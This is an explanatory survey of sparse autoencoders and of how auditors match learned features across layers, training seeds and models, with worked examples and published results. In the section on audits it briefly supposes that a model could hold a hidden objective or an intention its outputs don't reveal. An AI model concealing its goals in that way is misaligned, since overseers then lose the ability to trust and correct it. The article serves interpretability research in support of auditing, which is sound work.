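# Shared concept dictionaries and context-specific features in auditing neural networks

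## Features, dictionaries and audits

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. The field exists because engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure but don't write its millions or billions of numerical weights by hand. Training sets the weights, and they come with no explanation of what they do.

Some interpretability tools describe a network with a dictionary, a long learned list in which each entry should correspond to one property of the input, such as being in Arabic script or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. An auditor has to decide whether to use one dictionary for every layer, every kind of text and even several models, or a separate dictionary for each. This choice affects both how accurate the description is and what the auditor can conclude from it.

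### Activations and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Its value at one layer for one token is an activation. (In an image model, the same word covers the vector for one patch of the image.)

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the arithmetic. Each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

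activation after layer ℓ = activation after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output

The activation at any layer is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because it is a sum, whatever one layer adds stays until a later layer adds something that cancels it.

### Why single neurons mix meanings

The simplest dictionary would be the network's own neurons, the individual coordinates of its activations. It would work if each neuron responded to one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in a vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts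 of cars.

The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. Suppose that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, but the features interfere with one another, so when one is present, others appear to be slightly present too. There is little interference if features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent most of the time, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

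Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in tiny networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

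Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons do not settle it. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still mixed meanings. They explain this with an example of four equally common features that never occur together, each predicting a different next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for only the first feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it is on for the first two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so mixing features gives better predictions. Whether or not superposition is the cause, the neurons are a poor list of features, so researchers have to search other directions in activation space.

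### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding those directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. The SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are called latents here because it is uncertain whether a given entry matches one of the network's features.

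An SAE works in three steps. The encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one score per latent. A sparsity rule then sets most of the scores to zero, leaving strengths z₁, z₂ and so on. Finally, the decoder adds up the directions of the surviving latents, each scaled by its strength, plus a fixed offset:

x̂ = offset + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The vector dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i, and m is usually at least several times the number of dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x.

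Designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. The original one sets negative scores to zero and adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The second term is the L1 penalty, and a larger λ gives fewer active latents. Penalising the number of active latents directly would be more natural, but that number does not change under small adjustments, so it gives gradient-based training no signal. Because the L1 penalty also falls as latents' strengths get smaller, it makes latents weaker than they should be, a side effect called shrinkage.

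TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k highest scores for each token, so every token has the same number of active latents, however much information it carries. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a method that lets this number vary by keeping the n × k highest scores across a batch of n tokens. In one of their dictionaries, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch comparison, so that the result for one token does not depend on the others in its batch. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each latent.

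A case in two dimensions shows the whole procedure. Take three latents with unit directions

- d₁ = (1, 0)
- d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2)
- d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

which point 120 degrees apart. Let the encoder use the same three directions, with no biases, so that each score is the dot product of the activation with a direction. For the activation (−1, √3) the scores are −1, 2 and −1. TopK with k = 1 keeps the second latent at strength 2, and the decoder returns 2 × (−1/2, √3/2) = (−1, √3). The reconstruction is exact, although three directions share a two-dimensional space. Under an L1 penalty with only the second latent active, the strength that minimises the loss would be 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4 that is 1.8 rather than 2, which is shrinkage.

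If the first and second features are both present at strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (1/2, √3/2), and the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. TopK with k = 2 picks the right two latents but gives each half its proper strength, so the reconstruction is half the correct size. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but break the first one. If all three features are present equally, the directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish this activation from one with no features present, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Sparse description works to the extent that features rarely combine in these ways.

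Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. The largest SAE had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. Roughly 65% were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researcher chooses the size of a dictionary, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

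### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the reconstructions match the activations and preserve what the model does with them. Three measures are common.

The mean squared error is the average of ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens. In the half-strength example above, the squared error is 1/4. This number is hard to read alone, because activations differ in size between layers and models. Explained variance puts it on a fixed scale:

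explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the SAE) / (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one no better than the constant guess scores 0. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65%.

The other measure is how much the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The researcher runs the model on some text, then runs it again with the reconstruction x̂ in place of the activation x, and records how much the loss rises. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.4 on every token, the loss would rise by about 0.22. Some papers convert the rise into a percentage of "loss recovered", using as a baseline the loss when the activation is deleted or replaced with its average, and percentages with different baselines are not comparable.

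These measures can disagree because squared error weighs a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how much the model depends on it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction. Scrambling that direction barely changed the model's output, except at the first token. An SAE whose training also took the model's output into account used two latents for it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, found a milder disagreement between the measures in Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba. Allowing 160 active latents per token instead of 80 hardly changed explained variance but generally brought the next-token loss closer to the original. The change in loss is more relevant for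 conclusions about behaviour, but it is an average, and over ordinary text it can look excellent while the dictionary misses something rare.

### Labels and steering

The latents of a newly trained SAE have numbers but no labels. To describe a latent in a few words, researchers run a large body of text through the model being studied, collect the passages where the latent is most active, and ask a language model what they have in common. They then test the label by having the language model either predict from the label alone where the latent will be active or grade how well the label fits the passages. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade passages from 0, for a label irrelevant to the text, to 3, for a label that cleanly identifies it.

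Labels for latents are usually less precise than they appear. Bricken and colleagues examined one latent for Arabic script in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share was 98% where the latent was strongly active and only 25% where it was barely active, so a label based on the strongest examples best describes strong activations. The latent was also inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different Arabic-script latent was active.

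Korznikov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, trained SAEs while holding one part at or near its random starting values. The latents of these SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of labels, against 0.90 for those of fully trained SAEs. A good score therefore shows that words can describe when a latent is active, but not that the model uses the concept they describe.

Steering directly tests whether a latent's direction affects the model's output. It sets the latent's strength to a chosen value c and lets the model continue from the altered activation. In practice, this means adding (c − zᵢ)dᵢ to the activation, which leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. In the two-dimensional example, changing the second latent from 2 to 0 moves the activation to the origin. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic latent to zero, the model became worse at predicting Arabic script.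 Holding the latent at its highest observed value changed the generated text in line with the label. He and colleagues used selected latents to push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. Such results show that a direction has an effect, but not that it is the only place where the model represents the concept. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal in particular.

### The auditor's choice

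An audit of a model, here, is an examination that ends in a claim other people will rely on. Typical claims are that a model has no hidden objective, or that a new version has not acquired a dangerous ability. The auditor may be the developer's own staff, an outside evaluator or a government body. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and a model could have an intention that its outputs don't reveal. These limits are why people want to look inside models, using a vocabulary that others can check and compare.

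That vocabulary can be shared in three respects, and a decision about one does not settle the others.

A dictionary can be shared across layers, but usually each layer has its own. He and colleagues, for example, trained separate SAEs for every layer of two Qwen3 models, at three sites within each layer. Because the residual stream carries directions forward, separate dictionaries can learn the same direction repeatedly. A crosscoder avoids this by reading and reconstructing several layers through one set of latents. *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) treats a crosscoder as the same encoder and decoder applied to the layers' concatenated activations.

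A concept dictionary can be shared across contexts or fitted to a single one, such as medical text. Sharing is the default, because most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained on a broad mixture of text and each latent keeps one label whether it is active in a contract, a computer program or a chat.

And it can be shared across models, whether these are two versions of one model or models from different developers.

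The best case for using one shared dictionary, rather than separate local ones, is that auditors make claims about the whole model, such as "This model never does X." Elhage and colleagues argue that being able to list all of a model's features would be a large step towards supporting such claims. A list for one layer or one kind of text cannot do this alone. With many separate lists, the auditor has to translate between them before comparing anything, and each translation could lose what the auditor is looking for.

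The best argument for local dictionaries is that a claim about a network is no better than the description it relies on. If layers, contexts and models differ in what they represent, a common list has to blur the differences or leave some out, and it would be likely to miss a dangerous peculiarity of one model in one situation. Auditors can't assume that the differences are small. Barez and colleagues find decent support for the view that different networks arrive at similar algorithms, but weaker support for the view that they arrive at the same internal representations.

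Both cases depend on being able to say when a latent in one place and a latent in another are the same.

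## When two latents count as the same feature

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two rules for deciding when features in different layers are the same. An earlier method by Yun and colleagues fits a single dictionary to every layer and treats features as the same if they have the same direction. A crosscoder treats them as the same if they are active on the same data, even if their directions differ. With separate dictionaries, a researcher has to work out after training which latents in one dictionary correspond to which in another.

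### Four tests

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for three tests of whether two latents match. The tests compare latent i from one dictionary with latent j from another. The latents have decoder directions dᵢ and dⱼ of length 1, and they activate with strengths zᵢ and zⱼ on each token.

The direction test uses the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, which for vectors of length 1 is their dot product:

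direction similarity = dᵢ · dⱼ

This is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It requires only the dictionaries' weights and no text.

The activation test compares the latents' strengths on the same tokens:

activation similarity = mean(zᵢzⱼ) / √(mean(zᵢ²) × mean(zⱼ²))

This is 1 if the strengths are always in proportion and 0 if the latents are never active together. Some researchers use the Pearson correlation instead, which first subtracts each latent's average strength. The difference is small for latents that are rarely active.

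The effect test removes each latent's contribution and compares the changes in the model's output. Let F(a) be the logits that follow from activation a, meaning the scores that the model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Removing latent i changes the logits by eᵢ = F(a − zᵢdᵢ) − F(a), and

effect similarity = mean(eᵢ · eⱼ) / √(mean(‖eᵢ‖²) × mean(‖eⱼ‖²))

The label test asks whether a person or a language model would say that the two latents' labels mean the same thing.

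Direction and activation are independent of each other. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either similarity can be 1 while the other is 0, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly. The effect test is related to both. If the rest of the model were linear, so that F multiplied the activation by a fixed matrix J, then

effect similarity = activation similarity × cosine between Jdᵢ and Jdⱼ

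So two latents that are never active on the same token have an effect similarity of 0, even if they have the same effect when active. The formula also shows why similar directions can have very different effects. The directions (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine of 0.98, but if the output doesn't depend on the first coordinate, removing one latent pushes the output in the opposite direction from removing the other. Real models are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best when the removed contributions are small.

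### Two layers and six tokens

In this made-up example activations have two dimensions. Latent A belongs to the dictionary for layer 1 and has direction (1, 0). Latents B and C belong to the dictionary for layer 2, with directions (0, 1) and (1, 0). (Layer 1 also has a latent for food, which the table leaves out.)

| Token | Layer 1 activation | Strength of A | Layer 2 activation | Strength of B | Strength of C |
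|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (2, 0) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |
| Oslo | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Parma | (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| bread | (0, 1) | 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| soup | (0, 2) | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A has the same direction as C (similarity 1) and is perpendicular to B (similarity 0). But A's activations are more similar to B's than to C's. A and B have equal strengths on every token, so their activation similarity is 9/√(9 × 9) = 1. A and C are active together only on "Parma", as in the ham, so their activation similarity is 4/9, or about 0.44. A researcher who matched latents by direction would conclude that a latent for cities had become a latent for food.

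Suppose layer 2 swaps the two coordinates. Removing A from "Parma" at layer 1 leaves (0, 2), which layer 2 turns into (2, 0). Removing B at layer 2 also leaves (2, 0), so later layers receive the same vector in both cases. The same is true for the other five tokens, so A and B have the same effect, and the effect test agrees with the activation test.

### Harder cases

A direction can also rotate slowly from layer to layer. If it turns 20 degrees per layer, latents in neighbouring layers have a cosine of 0.94, which most researchers would accept as a match. After five layers it has turned 100 degrees and the cosine is −0.17. A chain of good matches between neighbours can therefore connect two latents that are unrelated by the direction test. This matters in practice because crosscoders show that many features' directions drift substantially between layers. Rotation does not affect the activation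 test.

The direction test usually has no meaning between two models. An engineer could shuffle the coordinates of a network's residual stream, rearrange the weights to match, and get a network with identical outputs but different decoder directions. Nothing makes models trained from different random starts use the same coordinates, and they may not have the same number of them. The number of dimensions can also differ within one model. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) note in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* that the published attention dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, work in 2,048 dimensions and the residual-stream dictionaries in 2,304, so the dot product between their decoder directions is undefined. The activation test only requires running both models on the same text, divided into the same tokens.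 The effect test also requires the models to share an output vocabulary.

The activation test can fail to separate distinct features that always occur together. In a collection where all the legal texts are in French and all the French texts are legal, latents for "French" and "legal" would be active on the same tokens. Their activation similarity could be 1, even though removing them would affect different words. Testing on more varied text would separate them, but an SAE trained only on this collection might learn a single latent for both. If the two features each contribute a vector of size z, in perpendicular directions, two latents incur an L1 penalty of 2z. One latent pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of √2 × z, about 1.4z. Once the features are merged this way, no test of sameness can recover the distinction.

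Activation similarity therefore depends on the text used to measure it. Suvorikova and colleagues compared fixed dictionaries for a one-million-parameter model on two kinds of children's stories. The average mismatch between dictionaries was 2.6% higher on stories about families than on stories about animals. Three larger models showed no reliable difference, so the size of this dependence is uncertain.

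Labels are an unreliable test of whether two latents are the same feature. A label describes the text on which a latent is active, so two latents with the same label can do different things. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, cite Arad and colleagues' distinction between latents that mainly detect patterns in the input and latents that have an understandable effect on the output. The usual labelling procedure doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Laptev and colleagues discuss a latent labelled "mentions of London and its associated contexts" that made Gemma write about fashion and exhibitions when other researchers steered it strongly. Another latent with the same label might not have this effect.

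The opposite error, giving different labels to matching latents, is easy to find. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) traces a latent for panic through six layers of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. The latents in neighbouring layers had a correlation of at least 0.96, but their labels ranged from instances of the word "panic" to a sense of urgency or crisis. In another pair, with a correlation of 0.99, one label mentioned padding and cushioning and the other mentioned objects with flat surfaces. The researchers checked the text and found that the first latent was active on the words "pad" and "pads".

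### Matching dictionaries after training

The simplest way to match two dictionaries is to pair each latent with its most similar counterpart and accept the pair if the similarity is above a threshold. How much the dictionaries seem to have in common then depends on the threshold. Balcells and colleagues chose a correlation of 0.95 by showing a person pairs near a candidate threshold, asking whether the two latents in each pair seemed to mean the same thing, and adjusting the threshold. The person saw GPT-3.5's labels, so the threshold for the activation test depended partly on the label test, which is unreliable.

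Nearest-neighbour matching can pair several latents with the same partner. One-to-one assignment uses each latent at most once and maximises the total similarity across pairs. Suppose latent A has similarities of 0.9 with C and 0.8 with D, while B has 0.8 with C and 0.1 with D. Both A and B are closest to C, but the best assignment pairs A with D and B with C, for a total of 1.6. Pairing A with C and B with D would total only 1.0. The standard procedure is the Hungarian algorithm, which *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses to follow latents from one stage of a model's training to the next. Because assignment can give a latent a partner even when nothing resembles it, the study accepts only pairs with a similarity of at least 0.5.

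Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, use one-to-one assignment to match latents across layers of Gemma 2 2B. They assume that neighbouring layers have roughly the same latents in a different order. Without using any text, they search for the permutation that minimises the squared distance between the dictionaries' weights. For decoder vectors, this is equivalent to maximising the sum of the dot products between matched vectors.

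Matching latents across layers requires a correction for scale. Gemma's dictionaries use JumpReLU, so each latent has its own threshold θ, and thresholds rise in later layers as activations get longer. Balagansky and colleagues use a step they call folding, which multiplies each decoder vector by θ and divides the matching encoder weights by θ. Folding leaves the dictionary's output unchanged but gives the decoder vectors lengths that reflect how strongly each latent typically activates. A language model that compared the labels of matched latents rated the matches higher with folding than without it.

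From about layer 10 onwards, similarity between matched latents declined gradually and remained significant for about five layers. In the earliest layers, almost no pairs had the same meaning. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dictionaries, whose average number of active latents varied between 59 and 141 over the first five layers. The match improved when they used dictionaries with more similar averages. In a check that did not involve labels, they encoded the activation at one layer, reordered the latents, and decoded with the next layer's dictionary, skipping the layer between. After layer 10 this raised the prediction loss only slightly, so the matches preserve much of the information the model uses for prediction.

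A permutation matches latents one to one, so it cannot represent one latent that becomes two. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent and another divides the same activity between two latents with the same direction. One accounts for 64% of the original's mean squared strength and the other for 36%. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the activation similarities are the square roots of these shares, 0.8 and 0.6. Neither similarity passes a threshold of 0.95, although together the two latents reproduce the original exactly.

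Their alternative, optimal transport, spreads each latent's weight over several counterparts in the way that minimizes the total mismatch. Matches can be partial, and they can be stronger in one direction than the other. In one comparison, two latents were both most active on "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight.

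### Feature-flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues also drop the one-to-one requirement, and they include each layer's attention and MLP modules in the comparison. For a latent in the residual stream after a layer, they find the closest decoder direction in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the earlier residual stream has a close match, the layer probably passed the feature on. Close matches in both the earlier residual stream and a module suggest that the layer modified the feature, and a close match only in a module suggests that the layer created it. Some latents have no close match in any of the three places. The authors repeat the comparison layer by layer to build a feature-flow graph.

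One graph leads to a latent for particle physics at layer 24. Its ancestor at layer 7 had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent for datasets and measurements, but only 0.30 with its closest match in the previous residual stream. Laptev and colleagues infer that the MLP added the theme of measurement to an existing feature. The graph for the London latent contains latents about fashion in the first half of the model, which could explain the odd steering result. Both explanations rely on the latents' labels and on interpreting the graph after the fact.

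Another test of the links was to remove a latent's matched predecessor and check whether the latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest, so cosine similarity does help identify causal links. When a latent had several active predecessors, it usually stayed on until all of them were removed. In Gemma, the most common category was latents with no active predecessor, which may reflect matching errors, stray activity or causes that the method misses.

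### What happens to features between layers

Balcells and colleagues used the activation test to ask the same question. They compared all of the about six billion pairs of latents in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, over ten million tokens.

Some latents, such as the one for panic, pass through a layer almost unchanged. But at a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the latents at each layer had no counterpart in the next or previous layer, and in later layers the figure rose to 80%. To check whether the next layer's dictionary had failed to represent the missing features, the researchers looked for the old directions in the part of the activation that the dictionary did not reconstruct, and found no sign of them. The researchers suggest that the features had split or merged.

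Other latents combine earlier ones. To find these, Balcells and colleagues measured how often the earlier latent was active when the later one was (necessity) and how often the later one was active when the earlier one was (sufficiency). A latent for Estonia at layer 2 resembled a logical AND of two earlier latents that were each nearly necessary, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. A latent for the word "Life" resembled a logical OR of two earlier latents that were each nearly sufficient, one for organisations with "Life" in their names and one for terms such as "MetLife Stadium". In a case of specialisation, a layer 2 latent for "evidence" in courts, economics and science led to a layer 4 latent that covered only evidence in court.

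These are correlations, and their strength was only weakly related to the size of the causal effect measured by removing the earlier latent. This test could also miss a real cause, because a second latent may be enough to keep the later one active.

Laptev and colleagues report nearly the opposite trend in Gemma, where later layers mostly inherit their features and create few new ones. The two studies use different models and different standards for a match. A correlation of 0.95 is a strict requirement, whereas Laptev and colleagues count a feature as inherited if its closest match by direction is active on the same token. A figure for how many features persist therefore means little unless the matching test is also given.

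Researchers also disagree about which test works better. Balcells and colleagues tried decoder cosines and dropped them after unpromising early results, while Laptev and colleagues found that cosine matching predicted the next layer's activations better than permutations did. In *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, Cao, Do and Thai (2026) represent each latent by the distribution of activations on which it is active. This did better than a single vector in most of their main experiments on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, which favours using activation data when a researcher has the resources to collect it.

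### Values, pointers and the effect test

These methods all match latents by their directions or by when they are active. The effect test is closer to what an auditor usually wants to know, but it assumes that a latent's effect is stable enough to compare. Hoang and colleagues studied whether this assumption holds in Gemma 2 2B, using three types of dictionary for the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 latents.

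For each latent, they took up to 64 prompts on which it was active, removed the latent and recorded the change in the logits. They measured this change from the output of the full reconstruction rather than that of the original activation, so that the dictionary's own error did not count as an effect. They then scaled every change to length 1 and averaged the cosine over all pairs of prompts. A high average means that removing the latent pushes the output in a consistent direction across prompts. Where the average was low, they looked for weaker patterns, such as changes that all lie in a space of a few dimensions. Changes with no such pattern are diffuse.

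They borrow two terms from programming, where a value is a piece of stored information and a pointer says where to find one. A value-like latent is tied to fixed information, such as the country that Paris is in. A pointer-like latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase. Hoang and colleagues found value-like latents by searching for those that could change a city's country without changing its other attributes. For pointer-like latents they looked for ones active on at least 90% of the examples in tasks such as copying random words or applying rules about invented creatures. (They also included a translation task, which mixes the two types.)

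The pointer-like latents clearly mattered to the model's performance. Removing nine of them in one dictionary cut accuracy on a task of matching words to labels from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at about 94% on average. But their effects rarely kept to one direction or a few dimensions. Among 239 cases, counting a latent once for each task, three had a single consistent direction, three lay in a few dimensions, 74 were diffuse and 159 fitted no category. This makes sense for copying, because a latent that helps to copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

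Value-like latents were more orderly. Of the 10,632 with enough data, about 19% had effects with some low-dimensional structure, but only 25 had the single consistent direction that steering usually assumes. The contrast between the two groups comes from one layer of one small model, and the groups were selected differently, which could account for part of it.

The effect test can mislead when applied to pointer-like latents. If a researcher averages each latent's effect over many prompts and then compares the averages, changes in different directions largely cancel, and two copies of the same latent may look unrelated when the prompts differ. Suvorikova and colleagues' formula avoids this by comparing the effects token by token, on the same text, before averaging, so two identical latents score 1 however much their effects vary.

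Running the model again for every latent takes a lot of compute, so in practice the effect test is mostly used to check matches that a less demanding test has proposed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have a high decoder cosine and how many pass an output test. In DINOv2, an image model from Meta, the share of pairs that passed the output test rose between layer 6 and layer 11.

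## Whether one layer has a single correct dictionary

Sharing a dictionary across layers or models makes most sense if each layer has a single correct dictionary to find. A simple check is to train an SAE twice on the same layer with the same text, changing only the random seed, which sets its starting weights. Any difference between the two dictionaries then comes from the SAE's training, not the network.

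*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls a dictionary canonical if it is unique (it has no equally good alternative), complete (it leaves out no feature) and atomic (none of its latents breaks down into simpler ones). Retraining tests only uniqueness. Whether a dictionary is complete and atomic depends on what happens when it gets larger.

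### Training the same dictionary twice

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents across the two SAEs, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for larger SAEs trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B.

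Adding more runs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these were easy to label. One was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in another dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with it, so a researcher who had trained only that other SAE would have missed the feature.

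A larger experiment gave a more favourable result. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a latent whose decoder cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. With these settings, about 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

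Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measure agreement with the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of m latents with directions of length 1,

PW-MCC = (|d₁ · d′₁| + |d₂ · d′₂| + … + |dₘ · d′ₘ|) / m

where d′ᵢ is the partner of dᵢ in the one-to-one assignment that makes the total as large as possible. Their TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M reached about 0.80, with training settings chosen to maximise this score.

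| Model and site | Latents | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP | about 131,000 | share matched by both encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | share matched by both encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 16,384 | average share matched by decoder alone | 75% |
| Pythia 160M, residual stream | 16,384 | average decoder cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |

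Part of the gap between 30% and 75% may come from the different matching rules. If a latent's counterpart has a decoder cosine of 0.8 but an encoder cosine of 0.6, Gerasimov and colleagues count the latent as a match, while Paulo and Belrose count it as an orphan. The one-to-one requirement matters little, since each group got nearly the same result with and without it.

Llama 3 8B is also a much larger model than GPT-2 small, and its dictionary has eight times as many latents. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added latents, but this may not hold in every model. When Gerasimov and colleagues quadrupled the dictionary at layer 7 of GPT-2, the share of stable latents barely changed. At layer 7 of Pythia 160M, the same change raised the share of unstable latents from 6% to 47%. Stability also varies with the depth of the layer. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable at layer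 4 and 3% at layer 10. With so many differences at once, it is impossible to say how much each contributes to the gap.

The PW-MCC is an average similarity, not a share of latents. If 75% of pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.35, the PW-MCC would be 0.80, so the last two rows of the table could describe equally stable dictionaries. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) avoids this confusion by reporting three measures for the same SAEs: the average closest cosine, the share of latents above 0.7, and the share that pass the stricter test with encoders.

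These figures are also a baseline for comparing layers or models. If two dictionaries for one layer share 75% of their latents, finding the same share between neighbouring layers does not show that the layers differ. A shared seed can cause the opposite error, making layers seem more alike than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, the company's published collection for Gemma 2, started from the same seed. They think the matches Balagansky and colleagues found across Gemma's layers probably depend on this. Archetypal SAEs build their latents from combinations of training examples, and *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly attributes their apparent stability to shared starting weights.

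### What the unstable latents are

Unstable latents, the ones that fail to reappear, matter less on average to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction, four unstable ones for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Deleting the unstable latents reduced explained variance only slightly and had a modest effect on next-token loss, while deleting the smaller number of stable latents did much more damage.

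Unstable latents also tend to respond to spelling, such as the letters "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases such as "so as to" or to groups of related words. Among latents with good labels, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones.

Rarity explains part of the difference between dictionaries. In the Pythia dictionaries of Song and colleagues, the average cosine similarity between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most common. This is a problem for auditors because a dangerous behaviour may be rare.

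However, unstable latents contain more than noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. The unstable latents from different runs seem to cover the same region of activation space but divide it differently, much as two maps of a town can use grids set at different angles.

They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 features reappeared in almost every run, while latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 the region is much larger than a plane. Unstable latents occupy roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 620 for stable ones. The researchers do not claim that this mechanism explains every unstable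 latent. Where it does apply, a claim about the whole region could still hold after retraining, even though claims about its individual latents would not.

Training for longer does not solve the problem, since the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Pooling several runs worked better. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the latents from different SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the result. This dictionary was more stable than an ordinary SAE and explained about as much variance. Its labels scored slightly higher, but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information from the model. Some of its latents also became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. The method requires training several SAEs to produce one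 dictionary.

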